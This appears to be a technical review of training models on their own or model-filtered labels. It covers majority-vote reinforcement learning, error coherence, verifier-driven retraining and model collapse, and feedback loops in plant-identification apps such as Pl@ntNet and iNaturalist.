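Wilson and colleagues offer the best explanation of why wrong labels often do so little harm. Each problem has a gradient, the direction in which it would change the model's weights, and training adds up the gradients for a whole batch before making a single update. In the models the team measured, with batches of 64 to 128 problems, a problem's own gradient caused less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem.

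A wrong label therefore matters mainly if it pushes the weights in the same direction as other wrong labels. This is error coherence. Let G_true be the update for a batch with true labels and G_vote the update with majority answers. Wilson and colleagues split the second into two parts:

G_vote = (1 − β) G_true + E.

Here β is the shrinkage, the share of the true update that goes missing, and E is the part of the update at right angles to the true one. Shrinkage mostly just slows learning. Misdirection, R, is the length of E divided by the length of G_true, and it changes what the model learns. Its size is

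R² = ε × (s_e² / s_g²) × [1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e] / [1 + (B − 1)ρ_g].

B is the number of problems in the batch, and ε is the share with wrong labels. The typical sizes of the errors and the true gradients are s_e and s_g. The coherence of the errors, ρ_e, is 0 if they have no direction in common and 1 if they are identical, and ρ_g is the same measure for the true gradients.

Suppose half of the labels are wrong, the errors are as large as the true gradients, and ρ_g is 0.02. If the errors are unrelated, they mostly cancel out, so R is 0.29 with 256 problems and 0.10 with 2,560, and it keeps shrinking as the batch grows. If ρ_e is also 0.02, the errors are coherent and add up as fast as the true signal does, so R is 0.54 with 256 problems and never falls below 0.5, however large the batch.

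The error rate still matters when errors are coherent. For large batches, R approaches ε(s_e/s_g)√(ρ_e/ρ_g), so halving the error rate halves the remaining misdirection. A large enough batch can make up for any error rate only if ρ_e is zero.

Wilson and colleagues recorded the gradients of individual solutions on five models. They compared updates using the cosine, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. Even two updates with true labels differ if they come from different problems, so the fair baseline for how well majority-answer updates agree with true-label updates is how well true-label updates agree with each other.

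| Model | True labels vs true labels | Majority answers vs true labels | Estimate without sampling noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 |

The last column estimates the cosine for an unlimited number of problems. Measurement error can raise the estimate above 1, but 1 is within the margin of error for every model. On average, majority answers and true labels pushed the weights in essentially the same direction.

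A model can learn from its own majority answers even when many of them are wrong. In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, 76 of the analysed problems had a wrong majority answer. The combined update from the whole batch still made correct answers more likely on 82% of those problems, because of what the model learned from the rest of the batch.

The clearest test separates the number of errors from their coherence. Wilson and colleagues reversed the true rewards for some of Qwen3-1.7B-Base's solutions, giving 0 to correct ones and 1 to incorrect ones. They chose these solutions either at random or by applying one rule to every problem, which selected the longest correct solutions and the shortest incorrect ones.

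| Share reversed | Cosine, chosen at random | Cosine, chosen by the shared rule |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.003 | 0.773 |
| About 20% | 1.011 | 0.287 |
| About 30% | 1.036 | −0.129 |

The estimate for 30% random reversal is less certain than the others, but the theory also predicts 1. With 30% of the rewards reversed at random, a correct solution earns 0.7 on average and an incorrect one 0.3. The gap shrinks from 1 to 0.4, so the update is weaker, but correct solutions still earn more on every problem. Under the shared rule, the model instead learns to favor short solutions over long ones. At 30%, this rule's update points slightly away from the true one.

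### Why true labels still win

Wilson and colleagues show that single updates with true labels and with majority answers are nearly equivalent, but whole training runs can still differ. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base once with true labels and once with majority answers, using the same problems in the same order. After 20 steps, they tested both models on MATH-500, which was almost entirely separate from the training problems. Accuracy on single answers rose by 26.2 points with true labels and 23.7 points with majority answers. Accuracy of the majority answer over 64 solutions rose from 74.7% to 84.5% with true labels, but only to 77.2% with majority answers.

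Majority-vote training therefore achieved about 90% of the gain in single answers but only about a quarter of the gain in the vote. It mostly taught the model to give, on its first attempt, answers it would previously have reached by voting. Doubling the batch size did not close the gap in an earlier test, at step 10, so misdirected individual updates are probably not the cause.

Errors may build up across updates. Over nine steps, the errors from different steps had an average cosine similarity of 0.03, compared with 0.40 for the true gradients. Even this small similarity made the total error grow slightly faster than it would have with unrelated errors.

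These results are consistent with the failures that Pan and colleagues and Shafayat and colleagues found. Wilson and colleagues' runs lasted only 26 steps, while the collapse on DAPO came after hundreds. The short runs also showed early signs of the consensus trap. The gap between average reward and true accuracy grew from 9 to 15 points in the majority-vote run but stayed at 9 to 10 in the run with true labels. Giving the same answer to every problem is about as coherent as an error can be, so larger batches can't cancel it out once it starts to form.

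Shafayat and colleagues found fixed labels stable and about as good as fresh ones. When Wilson and colleagues used labels from the original model at step 20, the labels were nearly as accurate as fresh labels but delivered only 63% of the true update, compared with 98% for fresh ones. Both findings can be right, even though they seem to disagree. Fixed labels may teach the model less at each step, but they can't drift with it towards a single answer.

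### Would an agreement filter make errors coherent?

Errors that pass an agreement filter are probably coherent if the model's mistakes have a common cause. This is an inference from Wilson and colleagues' formula, because nobody in these studies measured the coherence of those errors.

Majority-vote labels always match the model's own most common answer, yet their errors were unrelated in the experiments, so agreement alone isn't enough to make errors coherent. Wrong answers to maths problems are probably too specific to reinforce one another. One might be 17 and another 3/4, and no single tendency would produce both. By contrast, the film program has only two labels and one typical mistake, reading sarcasm as praise, so every sarcastic review labelled positive pushes it towards that same mistake.

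An agreement filter would remove many of the unrelated errors and keep most of the coherent ones. Suppose people label 900 plain reviews and 100 sarcastic ones, and mislabel 40 of the plain ones through carelessness and 40 of the sarcastic ones because they miss the sarcasm. As before, the program is right on 95% of plain reviews and 20% of sarcastic ones. We also assume that, within each kind, its mistakes are unrelated to people's.

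The filter then accepts 863 reviews, including only two of the 40 careless errors but 32 of the 40 missed jokes. The share of false labels falls from 8% to 3.9%, so the data look cleaner. But among sarcastic reviews, the share of false labels rises from 40% to 73%, because the filter also rejects 48 of the 60 correct labels. Most of the accepted labels on sarcastic reviews are now wrong in the same way.

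Even if every submitted label were correct, the missing corrections could have the same effect as a consistent error, because they would all have pushed the program towards recognising sarcasm.

### Rewards from another model

If a model's own judgement repeats its mistakes, another model's judgement might not. Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, reward an answer according to how likely a separate model, the verifier, considers its wording. The reward for each token is

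log P_verifier(token | prompt and earlier tokens),

which is higher when the verifier finds the token less surprising. This needs no vote, so it also works for open-ended requests, where no two answers are the same.

They trained small models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on such requests, and two other language models judged the results. In one set of tests, they kept the model being trained the same and changed the verifier. The judges preferred the trained model's answers to the original's by the following margins, counting ties as half a win:

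| Verifier | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|
| A model with random weights | 55.8% |
| The original model itself | 63.0% |
| A larger model from another family | 70.0% |

A different model was more useful as a verifier than the model itself, but the larger verifier was also more capable, so this comparison can't separate the effect of independence from that of ability. A larger verifier from the same family brought no extra gain, which suggests that independence matters too. The random verifier's 55.8% shows that part of the improvement did not depend on the verifier's judgement.

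The reward measures whether an answer is unsurprising to the verifier, not whether it is true. Gorbett and Shirazi warn that longer training might make the model imitate the verifier's style. If both models had learned the same misconception from similar data, they would find the same false answer unsurprising, and error coherence would again be a problem. Wilson and colleagues found a mild case of this with a reward model, which is trained to predict which answers people prefer. Its update had a cosine of 0.982 with the true update, measurably below 1, because it favoured certain kinds of answer on every problem.

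### Solving new problems

Some evidence from 2026 suggests that majority-vote training can do more than make a model repeat answers it already often gives. Before Wilson and colleagues trained their model, its majority answers were wrong for 66 of the 134 hardest MATH-500 problems. After 20 training steps on other problems, its majority answers were correct for 13 of those 66 (19.7%), compared with the 7.3% they would expect from sampling new solutions alone. Only three of the other 68 went from right to wrong. The model may already have solved some of the 13 occasionally, so this doesn't show that it learned to solve problems it previously couldn't.

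Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov (2026), in *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, looked at problems that a model had never solved in 32 attempts. Their method, consensus self-distillation, uses the majority's reasoning as well as its answer:

1. The model writes 32 solutions, and the method selects the one with the majority answer that the model considers most likely.
2. A frozen copy of the model, the teacher, reads this solution as a reference. It then goes through all 32 solutions and estimates the probabilities of the next token at every point.
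3. The model being trained, the student, learns to match those probabilities without seeing the reference.

The student therefore learns from every token of every solution, rather than from one reward per solution. On 83 AMC problems, the method raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct's single answers from 66.0% to 76.5%. Test-time reinforcement learning reached 70.3%, and a teacher that read verified correct solutions reached 76.9%. A stricter voting method from *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) reached 71.0%. It rewards an answer only when the consensus is strong, and it also learns from answers that are probably wrong.

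The share of problems that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts also rose:

| Problems | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AMC | 85.5% | 90.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 56.7% | 66.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 46.7% | 63.3% |
| GPQA | 74.2% | 73.7% |
| MATH-500 | 97.2% | 96.8% |

The first three sets are small, and together the gains total only 12 problems out of 143. Failing 32 times also doesn't prove that a model couldn't solve a problem, since a model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 72% chance of failing 32 times in a row. But with 64 new attempts per AMC problem, the trained model outperformed the original for any number of attempts, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole difference there.

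Disagreement among solutions was useful for training. Accuracy on AMC fell from 76.5% to 72.1% when Gkountouras and colleagues used only problems where at least half of the solutions agreed, and to 73.0% when they trained only on solutions with the majority answer. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the related criticism that majority voting discards all information about the less common answers, even though one of them may be correct.

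The effect also depended on the original vote. Gkountouras and colleagues combined 1,493 results from three models and called a vote confident if at least half of the solutions agreed:

| Original majority answer | Results | Change in single-answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, not confident | 239 | +21.5 points |
| Correct, confident | 875 | +4.3 points |
| Wrong, not confident | 338 | +2.6 points |
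| Wrong, confident | 41 | −3.0 points |

Confident mistakes were rare here, which helps explain why the average result was so good. A model whose answers more often agreed on the same mistake would probably benefit less.

Majority-vote training can also lose correct answers that the model occasionally found before. Hwang and Hwang tried to prevent this on MATH-500 by adding a bonus for rare answers. The model then solved more problems at least once in 32 attempts, but its single answers were less accurate than with the majority-vote reward alone. They also prove, in their simplified model, that exploration that treats all answers alike can preserve a correct minority answer but can't make it the majority. The bonus is therefore most useful when something other than the vote can identify the correct answer.

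## What happens when generated data are filtered and fed back for many rounds?

When a generative model trains for many rounds on its own filtered output, it tends to move towards the kind of output the filter is most likely to keep. The early rounds often improve the model, because the filter removes bad examples. Whether the model ends up close to the truth depends on what information the filter adds beyond what is already in the model.

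Without a filter, the main risk is model collapse, the loss of quality and variety in models trained on earlier models' output. Suppose a model consists only of the average and variance (a measure of spread) of a set of numbers. In each round, it generates new numbers and re-estimates both values from those alone. Rare values that one sample misses become less likely in the next, so the variance eventually shrinks to zero while the average drifts. Xu, He and Cheng (2025) note in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* that the error grows without limit if every round uses the same number of examples.

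Keeping the original data and every later batch prevents collapse. With 100 numbers per round, the expected variance settles at about 98% of its original value, according to a formula quoted by Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) reports experiments where accumulating data also prevented collapse in language models and image generators.

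### Convergence to the verifier's belief

Yi and colleagues studied how adding a verifier changes this process. Their model first learns its weights from real data. In each later round, it generates noisy labels and learns new weights only from those close enough to the verifier's predictions. The verifier is imprecise, but the true weights lie within its tolerance.

Their appendix contains a simpler version in which the model only has to estimate an average. Suppose the true average is 50, with a standard deviation of 10, but a small real sample puts it at 44. The verifier accepts any number between 40 and 64. If the model generates a very large batch each time, its estimate changes as follows:

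| Round | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Real data only | 44.0 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 49.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 50.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 51.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 51.8 | 1.8 |
| After many rounds | 52.0 | 2.0 |

The estimate settles at 52 because that is the midpoint of the accepted range. It passes close to the truth on the way, so anyone who stopped after two rounds would think the method worked very well. If the verifier accepted everything below 64, with no lower limit, the estimate would keep reaching new lows forever.

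Yi and colleagues prove the same kind of result for linear regression. After k rounds, the expected squared distance between the model's weights, θ_k, and the verifier's, θ_c, is at most

ρ^(2k) × E‖θ_0 − θ_c‖² + noise.

Here θ_0 is the model learned from real data and ρ is a number between 0 and 1. The noise term vanishes if the batches keep growing. The real data matter only through θ_0, and their influence shrinks with every round. A stricter verifier makes the weights converge faster but doesn't change their limit. Without a verifier, only random noise moves the weights.

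A single round of filtering reduces variance but adds bias. In the example, an average of n real numbers has an expected squared error of 100/n. By Yi and colleagues' formula, filtering a very large generated batch changes this to roughly 15/n + 1.5. With 20 real numbers, the error falls from 5 to about 2.2. With 200, it rises from 0.5 to about 1.5. A slightly biased verifier is therefore most useful when real data are scarce.

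Yi and colleagues found a similar pattern with images. They trained a small image generator on 500 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own output. The verifier was a network trained to tell real digits from generated ones. For each digit, they kept the 10% of images it rated most realistic, so that the easiest digits wouldn't dominate the data.

FID measures image quality by comparing the features of generated and real images, and a lower score means the two are more alike. The best filtered model reached an FID of 21.17, compared with 17.56 for a model trained on all 60,000 real images. Unfiltered retraining made the images much worse. The strongest verifier had itself trained on all 60,000 images, so it could pass on information from real digits that the generator had never seen. Weaker verifiers brought smaller gains or none. When the generator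 also started with all 60,000 images, filtering no longer improved its FID, although it still prevented a collapse.

A second measure, the negative ELBO, showed the reversal that the theory predicts. It is lower when a model accounts better for unseen test images, and it improved for about 10 to 15 rounds and then worsened. It ended at about 111, compared with 92 for a model trained on all the real images. FID kept improving in the later rounds, so the digits looked sharper while the model fitted real digits less well.

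In a test on news summaries, a small language model retrained on summaries filtered by a verifier improved for several rounds and then levelled off, while retraining on unfiltered summaries brought no real gain. The verifier scored each summary by its overlap with a human-written one. Because it had these reference answers, the test doesn't show what happens when the verifier is biased.

### When the model is its own verifier

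If a model verifies its own output, Yi and colleagues' mathematics suggests that filtering adds no outside knowledge. This is an inference, since they assume a separate verifier with fixed weights.

Suppose the model estimates the average at 44 and accepts only numbers within 12 of its own estimate. The accepted numbers lie evenly on both sides of 44, so their average is still 44, apart from sampling noise. A stricter tolerance reduces the spread of the accepted numbers but doesn't move the estimate towards 50. If the verifier is instead a frozen copy of the seed model, it keeps pulling later models back to the seed's estimate, which is also 44.

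*Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) supports part of this inference with an experiment in which a model often produced a good answer but failed to pick it out. The model was trained to calculate eigenvalues, a set of numbers that characterise a matrix, and wrote 50 candidate answers for each problem. At least one candidate was within 1% of the truth for 60.4% of the problems, but the candidate the model rated most likely was that accurate for only 19.2%. This was slightly worse than the 20.2% it achieved by writing a single answer.

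Their second experiment seems to support the opposite conclusion. They trained the language model Llama-2 on an eighth of a news dataset and had it summarise all the articles. They then trained a new copy of Llama-2 on only the summaries whose words the first model had rated most probable. The new model outperformed the first. Although Llama-3 wrote better summaries, using it to select the training summaries worked about as well as selecting them at random.

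Feng and colleagues attribute the difference between the two tests to what the model could choose from. In the eigenvalue test it chose among answers to the same problem, while in the news test it also chose among articles, most of which were new to it. Those articles brought in outside information, even though the summaries didn't. The model's preference for easy examples may also have helped it learn from a small dataset. The news test had only one round of selection, so it doesn't show that such gains would continue over more rounds.

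### When the filter knows only part of the world

Yi and colleagues' theory tracks the model's average prediction and holds the amount of random noise fixed. Qiao and colleagues also track the variety of the data and find that a biased filter can destroy it even when the original data are kept.

They have in mind a hospital or bank that can't pool its records with others. It generates extra data and keeps the examples that most resemble its own records, which cover only part of the population. In the mathematical version, the filter keeps a fixed share α of each generated batch, choosing the examples closest to a target u*. The selected examples join all the earlier data, and the next model learns from the whole pool. Qiao and colleagues prove that the pool's average moves to u* and its variance falls to zero, at a rate of at most about

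t^(−ψ),

where t is the number of rounds and ψ is a positive number that depends on how much variety the filter removes.

A one-dimensional example shows why. Suppose the data follow a bell curve, the target is at its centre and the filter keeps the closest half of each batch. That half has only about 14% of the full curve's variance. If each batch replaced the old data, the variance would fall to 14% of its previous value every round. If the data accumulate in equal batches, the batch from round t makes up only 1/(t + 1) of the pool, so the variance is multiplied by

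1 − 0.86/(t + 1).

With large batches, about 14% of the original variance remains after 10 rounds, 2% after 100 and 0.3% after 1,000. The original data stay in the pool but make up a smaller and smaller share of it. The filter also becomes stricter in absolute terms, because it always keeps the closest half of the model's current output.

The proof assumes that the data follow a bell-shaped distribution, that the filter's score has a single peak near the target, and that the model starts and stays in the region where selection moves it towards that peak. These assumptions fit a filter that favours examples close to one ideal much better than a filter that accepts many different kinds of good example.

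Qiao and colleagues tested repeated filtering and retraining on image generators. In each round, they generated four times as many images as they needed, used a filter to select a quarter of them, added those to a growing pool, and trained on a random sample from the pool. In one run, the filter chose the images closest to the average of a reference set containing only airplanes. The proportion of airplanes quickly rose relative to the nine other classes in the dataset, CIFAR-10.

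They also tested several filters with skewed reference sets, in which each party held an unrepresentative part of the real data. The FID scores after 10 rounds were:

| How they selected images | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 (photographs) | CelebA (faces) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 106 | 95 | 96 |
| Closest to the average reference image | 116 | 111 | 87 |
| Best match to the correlations in the reference set | 115 | 131 | 92 |
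| Closest to the centres of clusters of generated images | 102 | 89 | 87 |

The two filters that relied on the reference sets did worse than random selection on CIFAR-10 and STL-10. Choosing from every cluster of generated images did slightly better than random, perhaps because it doesn't favour one kind of image. All three methods helped with faces, and Qiao and colleagues suggest this is because faces are so alike in structure that the basics can be learned even from a biased reference set. Filtering reduced the damage from retraining when each party held a representative sample, so the skew in the reference data seems to be the problem. A method that combines scores from several parties did better than any of the filters in the table.

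Qiao and colleagues call this a confirmation-bias effect, because the filter tends to discard valid but unusual examples along with bad ones. Their filter compares examples with real data, which an agreement filter does not do, so it can at least add accurate information about what those data cover.

### Selection by human preference

People can also narrow a model's output just by choosing what they like. Midjourney, an image generator, offers four pictures for each request, and users pick the ones they want at a higher resolution. The public dataset JourneyDB consists of pictures that users picked this way. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) worked out what happens if each new model trains on such pictures.

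They give each image x a reward r(x), which is higher the more people like it. A user who sees K images picks each one with a probability proportional to e^(r(x)). If K is very large, one round of choosing and retraining changes the probability of an image from p(x) to

p(x) × e^(r(x)) / (average of e^(r) over the model's images).

Small preferences therefore compound. Suppose a model produces two styles equally often, and people slightly prefer one, with a reward gap of 0.2. The favoured style makes up 55% of the output after one round, 88% after 10 and 98% after 20. With only four images to choose from, the change is slower.

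Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average reward keeps rising until only the images with the highest reward are left. This happens even if nobody measures the reward or gives it to the model. With very large K, the process is equivalent to reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way to train a model on people's preferences, with a constraint on changing the model that weakens each round. Images that share the top reward keep their original proportions relative to one another, so the model can still produce a variety of images that people like equally.

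Experiments on CIFAR-10 used a classifier's output in place of human preferences. When the reward was the probability that an image showed an airplane, the generator ended up producing almost only airplanes. In a second test, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it predicted. This reward wasn't designed to favour any class, but the class proportions became more and more unequal over 10 rounds because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. A confidence threshold skews pseudo-labels in the same way, and here the effect built up over many rounds.

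In a test where curated images made up a third of the training data, mixing in real data kept the classes roughly equal while the reward still rose. But with four images per choice, the mathematical guarantee that the model stays close to the real data applies only if curated images make up less than a quarter of the training data. Real data may also fail to protect a model from people who choose badly on purpose. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, found that adding a limited amount of real data did not prevent harm from malicious choices.

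### How good must a verifier be?

A verifier can make many mistakes and still be useful, as long as it accepts correct examples more often than wrong ones. Feng and colleagues turn this into a formula for two-class problems. Let φ be the chance that the verifier accepts a correct label and ψ the chance that it accepts a wrong one (unrelated to Qiao and colleagues' ψ). The largest share of wrong labels that training can tolerate is

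p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ).

If the generator's error rate is below the threshold p*, most of the accepted labels are correct, and a model trained on unlimited data always matches the best possible classifier. Above p*, most of the accepted labels are wrong, and a model trained on unlimited data always gives the opposite of that classifier's answer.

A verifier that accepts 90% of correct labels and 30% of wrong ones has a p* of 75%, so it can make data usable even when nearly three quarters of the labels are wrong. A classifier that checks its own labels accepts all of them, right or wrong, so φ = ψ and p* is 50%, the same as with no filter.

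The formula also explains why Llama-3 did poorly as a selector. Feng and colleagues measured p* for each method before training, using a version of the formula adapted to summaries, and Llama-3 scored lower than Llama-2's own selection. A verifier's usefulness depends on how well it separates a particular generator's good outputs from its bad ones, not on how well it does the task itself.

In the eigenvalue task, training on 10 million unchecked answers produced a worse model than the generator, which had learned from only 200,000 true ones. Filtering the answers with a perfect verifier produced a model nearly twice as accurate as the generator. With 10 million examples, the new model overtook the generator once p* reached about 0.65. This only loosely matches the formula, since the generator was wrong about 80% of the time.

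The sharp threshold depends on errors behaving like random noise. Yi and colleagues object that a real generator's errors depend on the input. Coherent errors, such as a film classifier's repeated misreading of sarcasm, don't cancel out. In their own model, quality changes smoothly with the verifier's bias.

Even a perfect verifier can end up selecting what the model already knows. Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, studied a verifier that knows the true answers and accepts any response within a tolerance δ. The error in each response is the model's own error on that question plus random noise, whose typical size is s. (For language models, the sampling temperature plays a similar role to s.)

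Suppose the model's answers are typically 0.5 too high on easy questions and 5 too high on hard ones, and the tolerance is 1. If the noise level s is 0.5, many answers to easy questions pass, but almost no answers to hard ones do. If s is 5, about 10% of the answers to hard questions pass because the noise cancels most of the model's error. These answers are nearly right, so the model can learn from them.

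Sheen and Zhou prove a general version for linear regression. When s is larger than δ, the part of the squared prediction error that the model inherits from its original training shrinks by a factor of about

(δ/s)⁴.

If the noise is twice the tolerance, the inherited error falls to roughly a sixteenth of its previous size. The inherited error hardly changes, however many examples pass, if the noise is smaller than both the tolerance and the model's typical error. Too much noise is also harmful, because few answers pass and training on so few leaves more random error in the new model. With a tight enough tolerance, the inherited error shrinks by a constant factor each round.

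These results assume that training updates all the model's weights. Developers often update only some of them to save computing power, and in that case a stricter verifier can make the model worse. The frozen weights keep their errors, and the smaller set of accepted data makes it harder for the updated weights to compensate.

### Where the theories agree

All these theories predict that, in a closed loop, the filter eventually matters more than the original data. Depending on the theory, the model moves towards the verifier's weights, the local target or the highest reward, and it reaches the truth only if the filter selects for it.

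Ferbach and colleagues find that real data stabilise the model, while Qiao and colleagues prove that variety disappears even though the original data stay in the pool. The two results assume different shares of real data. Ferbach and colleagues add real data in the same proportion every round, whereas in Qiao and colleagues' proof the real share shrinks towards zero as generated data pile up. If the filter is biased, real data therefore have to remain a substantial part of what the model trains on, rather than just stay in the pool.

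The proofs rely on simple models, such as linear regression and bell curves, or on models that can learn any distribution perfectly. Most also assume that the filter's standard never changes. This is a serious limitation for self-validated datasets, because a filter based on the model's agreement changes every time the model is retrained.

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, come closest to this case. They assume that people gradually come to prefer what the model shows them. If w_t describes people's preferences in round t, the next round's preferences are

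w_(t+1) = (1 − β) × w_t + β × (average features of the new model's output),

where β is how quickly tastes adapt. With no real data, the loop has many possible end points. Any single item can take over completely if it starts out common enough and close enough to people's tastes, provided that no other item has the same features. The winner depends on where the loop starts, not on which item is best. This resembles the way an agreement filter can make a seed model's early mistakes permanent.

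Wei, Xie and colleagues also prove that if every round includes enough real data, training has only one possible end point, whatever the starting conditions. But the bound they use guarantees this only if curated data make up less than a sixth of the training set, or a much smaller share if people's preferences are strong. Less real data may be enough in practice, since the bound describes the worst case.

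## Do such loops occur in deployed systems?

Deployed systems often train on data that their own predictions helped to label or select, but there is little direct evidence of how much harm this does. Wildlife identification apps come closest to producing self-validated datasets, and some accept records largely because the model is confident. In lending, policing and recommendation, decisions based on a model determine which outcomes can be observed. Most accounts of the harm in these areas rest on simulation or inference.

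### Pl@ntNet and the model's vote

Pl@ntNet, which trains each new model on labels that users have confirmed or corrected, has all the parts of the loop. Lefort and colleagues studied its records of plants from south-western Europe between 2017 and October 2023, which include 6.7 million observations, 9 million votes and 823,251 users. At least 65% of the observations have only one vote, and 310,564 users voted only once, so a single vote can matter a good deal.

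A newcomer's vote has a weight of 0.74, and the weight rises with the number of species a user has identified correctly. An observation becomes valid, and so available for training, if its leading species has a total weight of at least 2 and at least 70% of all the weight cast. Newcomers alone can therefore validate an observation only if at least three of them agree. If three accept the same wrong suggestion, the error can enter the training data unless someone else objects.

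Lefort and colleagues also tested letting the model vote like any other user. Its weight rose drastically, and its votes overpowered those of the human users. If the model got credit as a voter for all 11,425 species in the data, its vote would weigh about 30, or about 40 times as much as a newcomer's. Users who disagreed with it would need a combined weight of about 71 to keep their own label valid. The next model would then learn mostly from the last one's predictions, which Lefort and colleagues call "a dangerous feedback loop".

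They therefore tried giving the model a fixed weight. It has to be below 2, because a vote of 2 is enough to validate an observation on its own, and above about 0.85, so that the model can block a label from a user whose weight is no more than 2. Only the upper limit stops the model from validating its own predictions. They chose 1.7, which is enough to block a label that two users with weights of 1.95 agree on.

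Under this limit, one newcomer who accepts a suggestion without looking closely would still be enough to validate it, because the model's weight of 1.7 and the newcomer's 0.74 add up to 2.44. A model weight below 1.26 would prevent that, but the model could then no longer block the two more experienced users. Another version also prevents it by letting the model's vote invalidate observations but never validate them, though this can't replace a wrong label with a right one.

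The version that let the model vote only when its confidence was at least 70% matched the experts' labels most often and kept the most data. Even so, Lefort and colleagues advise against using it before correcting the model's confidence estimates. On observations that users disagreed about, the model was overconfident in its most confident predictions, which made up about half of the cases.

All these tests replayed stored votes, and the live voting rule, as described, gives the model no vote. The tests showed the model's votes outweighing people's, but nobody trained a new model on the resulting labels, so the feedback loop that would follow is an inference.

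How closely Pl@ntNet's actual procedure resembles an agreement filter depends on how often users accept a wrong suggestion, which the vote counts don't reveal.

### The cost of requiring agreement

A rule that requires too much agreement among people can also lose data. Lefort and colleagues compared four ways of combining votes, using labels from 98 botanical experts as the truth. The disputed observations in the last column are those on which the voters did not all agree.

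| Rule | Accuracy on observations with an expert's vote | Species recovered from disputed observations |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 97% | 71% |
| Majority, giving more weight to users who usually agree with others | 98% | 73% |
| At least two votes and two-thirds agreement | 60% | 41% |
| Pl@ntNet's weighted vote | 99% | Almost 90% |

The two-thirds rule kept only 23% of the 6.7 million observations. In disputed cases, it recovered fewer than half of the species the experts had identified, and a model can't learn to recognise a species that is missing from its data.

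The accuracy column exaggerates the differences between the rules, so the loss of species is the more useful result. The scoring counts a discarded observation as wrong, and about 36% of the observations in the expert set had only one vote, so the two-thirds rule could not have scored above about 64%. The other rules had an advantage because the votes they combined included the experts' own. When an expert cast the only vote on an observation, a simple majority was bound to match the expert.

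The two-thirds rule comes from iNaturalist, another platform for recording wildlife, where it helps decide which observations become "Research Grade". But its drawback doesn't carry over directly to iNaturalist's own model. According to iNaturalist's *Which taxa are included in the computer vision suggestions*, training can use observations that haven't reached Research Grade, although it prioritizes those whose label matches the community's. A species needs at least 100 photos and 60 observations to be included. Test photos must have a community identification, so if users approve a wrong suggestion, the error can end up in the test set as well.

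### Do people follow the suggestions?

The loop in these apps depends on whether people accept suggestions they should reject. In *Problems with Computer Vision and new/inexperienced users*, a post on iNaturalist's forum, one user argues that they do. If several people select the same suggestion, the user argues, the algorithm in effect gets several votes, and the result then reinforces the algorithm. The user gives no data on how common this possible loop is.

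The best figures come from *Identification challenges of Castilleja (Orobanchaceae) on iNaturalist* (Bürger and Chory, 2024), which examined 105,218 observations of Indian paintbrushes, a group of about 200 similar-looking species. When the first identification used the model's suggestions, it matched the final one 53.3% of the time, compared with 48.5% without them. These observations also reached Research Grade faster, in a median of 3.5 days instead of almost eight.

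We would expect both results if the suggestions were useful, but also if later users tended to go along with them. Bürger and Chory did not recheck the final identifications, and they acknowledge that users sometimes confirm a mistake. People who use suggestions may also photograph different plants from those who don't. The figures include only observations that reached Research Grade, so they leave out any that a bad suggestion kept in dispute.

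Rare species are a particular problem. *Castilleja puberula* is a plant of conservation concern in Colorado. Bürger and Chory report that iNaturalist often suggests two of its more common relatives instead, and that many observations of the plant never reach Research Grade. *Castilleja christii* grows in a single population in Idaho. Only 10 of its 31 observations since 2021 had reached Research Grade, and users often mistook it for a more common species. These plants could easily stay below the minimum number of observations for training. The model would then keep suggesting their relatives, although the study did not follow successive versions of the model to check this.

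White, Soltis and colleagues (2023) are less worried. In *Quantifying error in occurrence data*, they cite earlier work, rather than a test of their own, to argue that suggestions may influence later identifications less than people have assumed. Their comparison of iNaturalist with museum collections is more direct evidence that the data are sound. According to Bürger and Chory's summary, the two did not differ significantly, though the museum specimens had slightly more misidentifications.

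iNaturalist marks identifications for which someone selected a suggestion, which might seem to make the influence easy to measure. But iNaturalist's *How can I tell if someone selected a computer vision suggestion?* (2023) explains that the mark can't distinguish a user who followed the model from one who already knew the species and wanted to avoid typing its name.

Laboratory experiments can separate the two. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, asked people to classify images of tissue samples with advice from a fictitious AI system that made a consistent mistake. People followed the wrong advice and kept making the same mistake after the advice stopped. If people who identify plants learn the same way, they may repeat the model's error even when they vote without looking at its suggestion. A later experiment, *Warning people about the risk of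 AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, found that a warning reduces the effect. Both experiments used an artificial task that participants had no prior knowledge of, so experienced botanists would probably be harder to mislead.

### Records accepted on the model's confidence

The closest real case to contributors submitting only what the model already gets right involves ObsIdentify, an app that identifies plants and animals from photos and reports its confidence. *Registreren waarnemingen met Obsidentify* (2026), a volunteer guide by the Dutch nature-education organisation IVN, recommends submitting observations through the app preferably at 100% confidence and never below 90%. The system automatically accepts observations at 100%.

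If a second photo lowers the confidence, IVN says the volunteer can try a third or fourth. If those don't help, it says it is better to remove the photo from the app and keep it elsewhere. The photos most likely to be removed from the app are therefore those that lowered the model's confidence.

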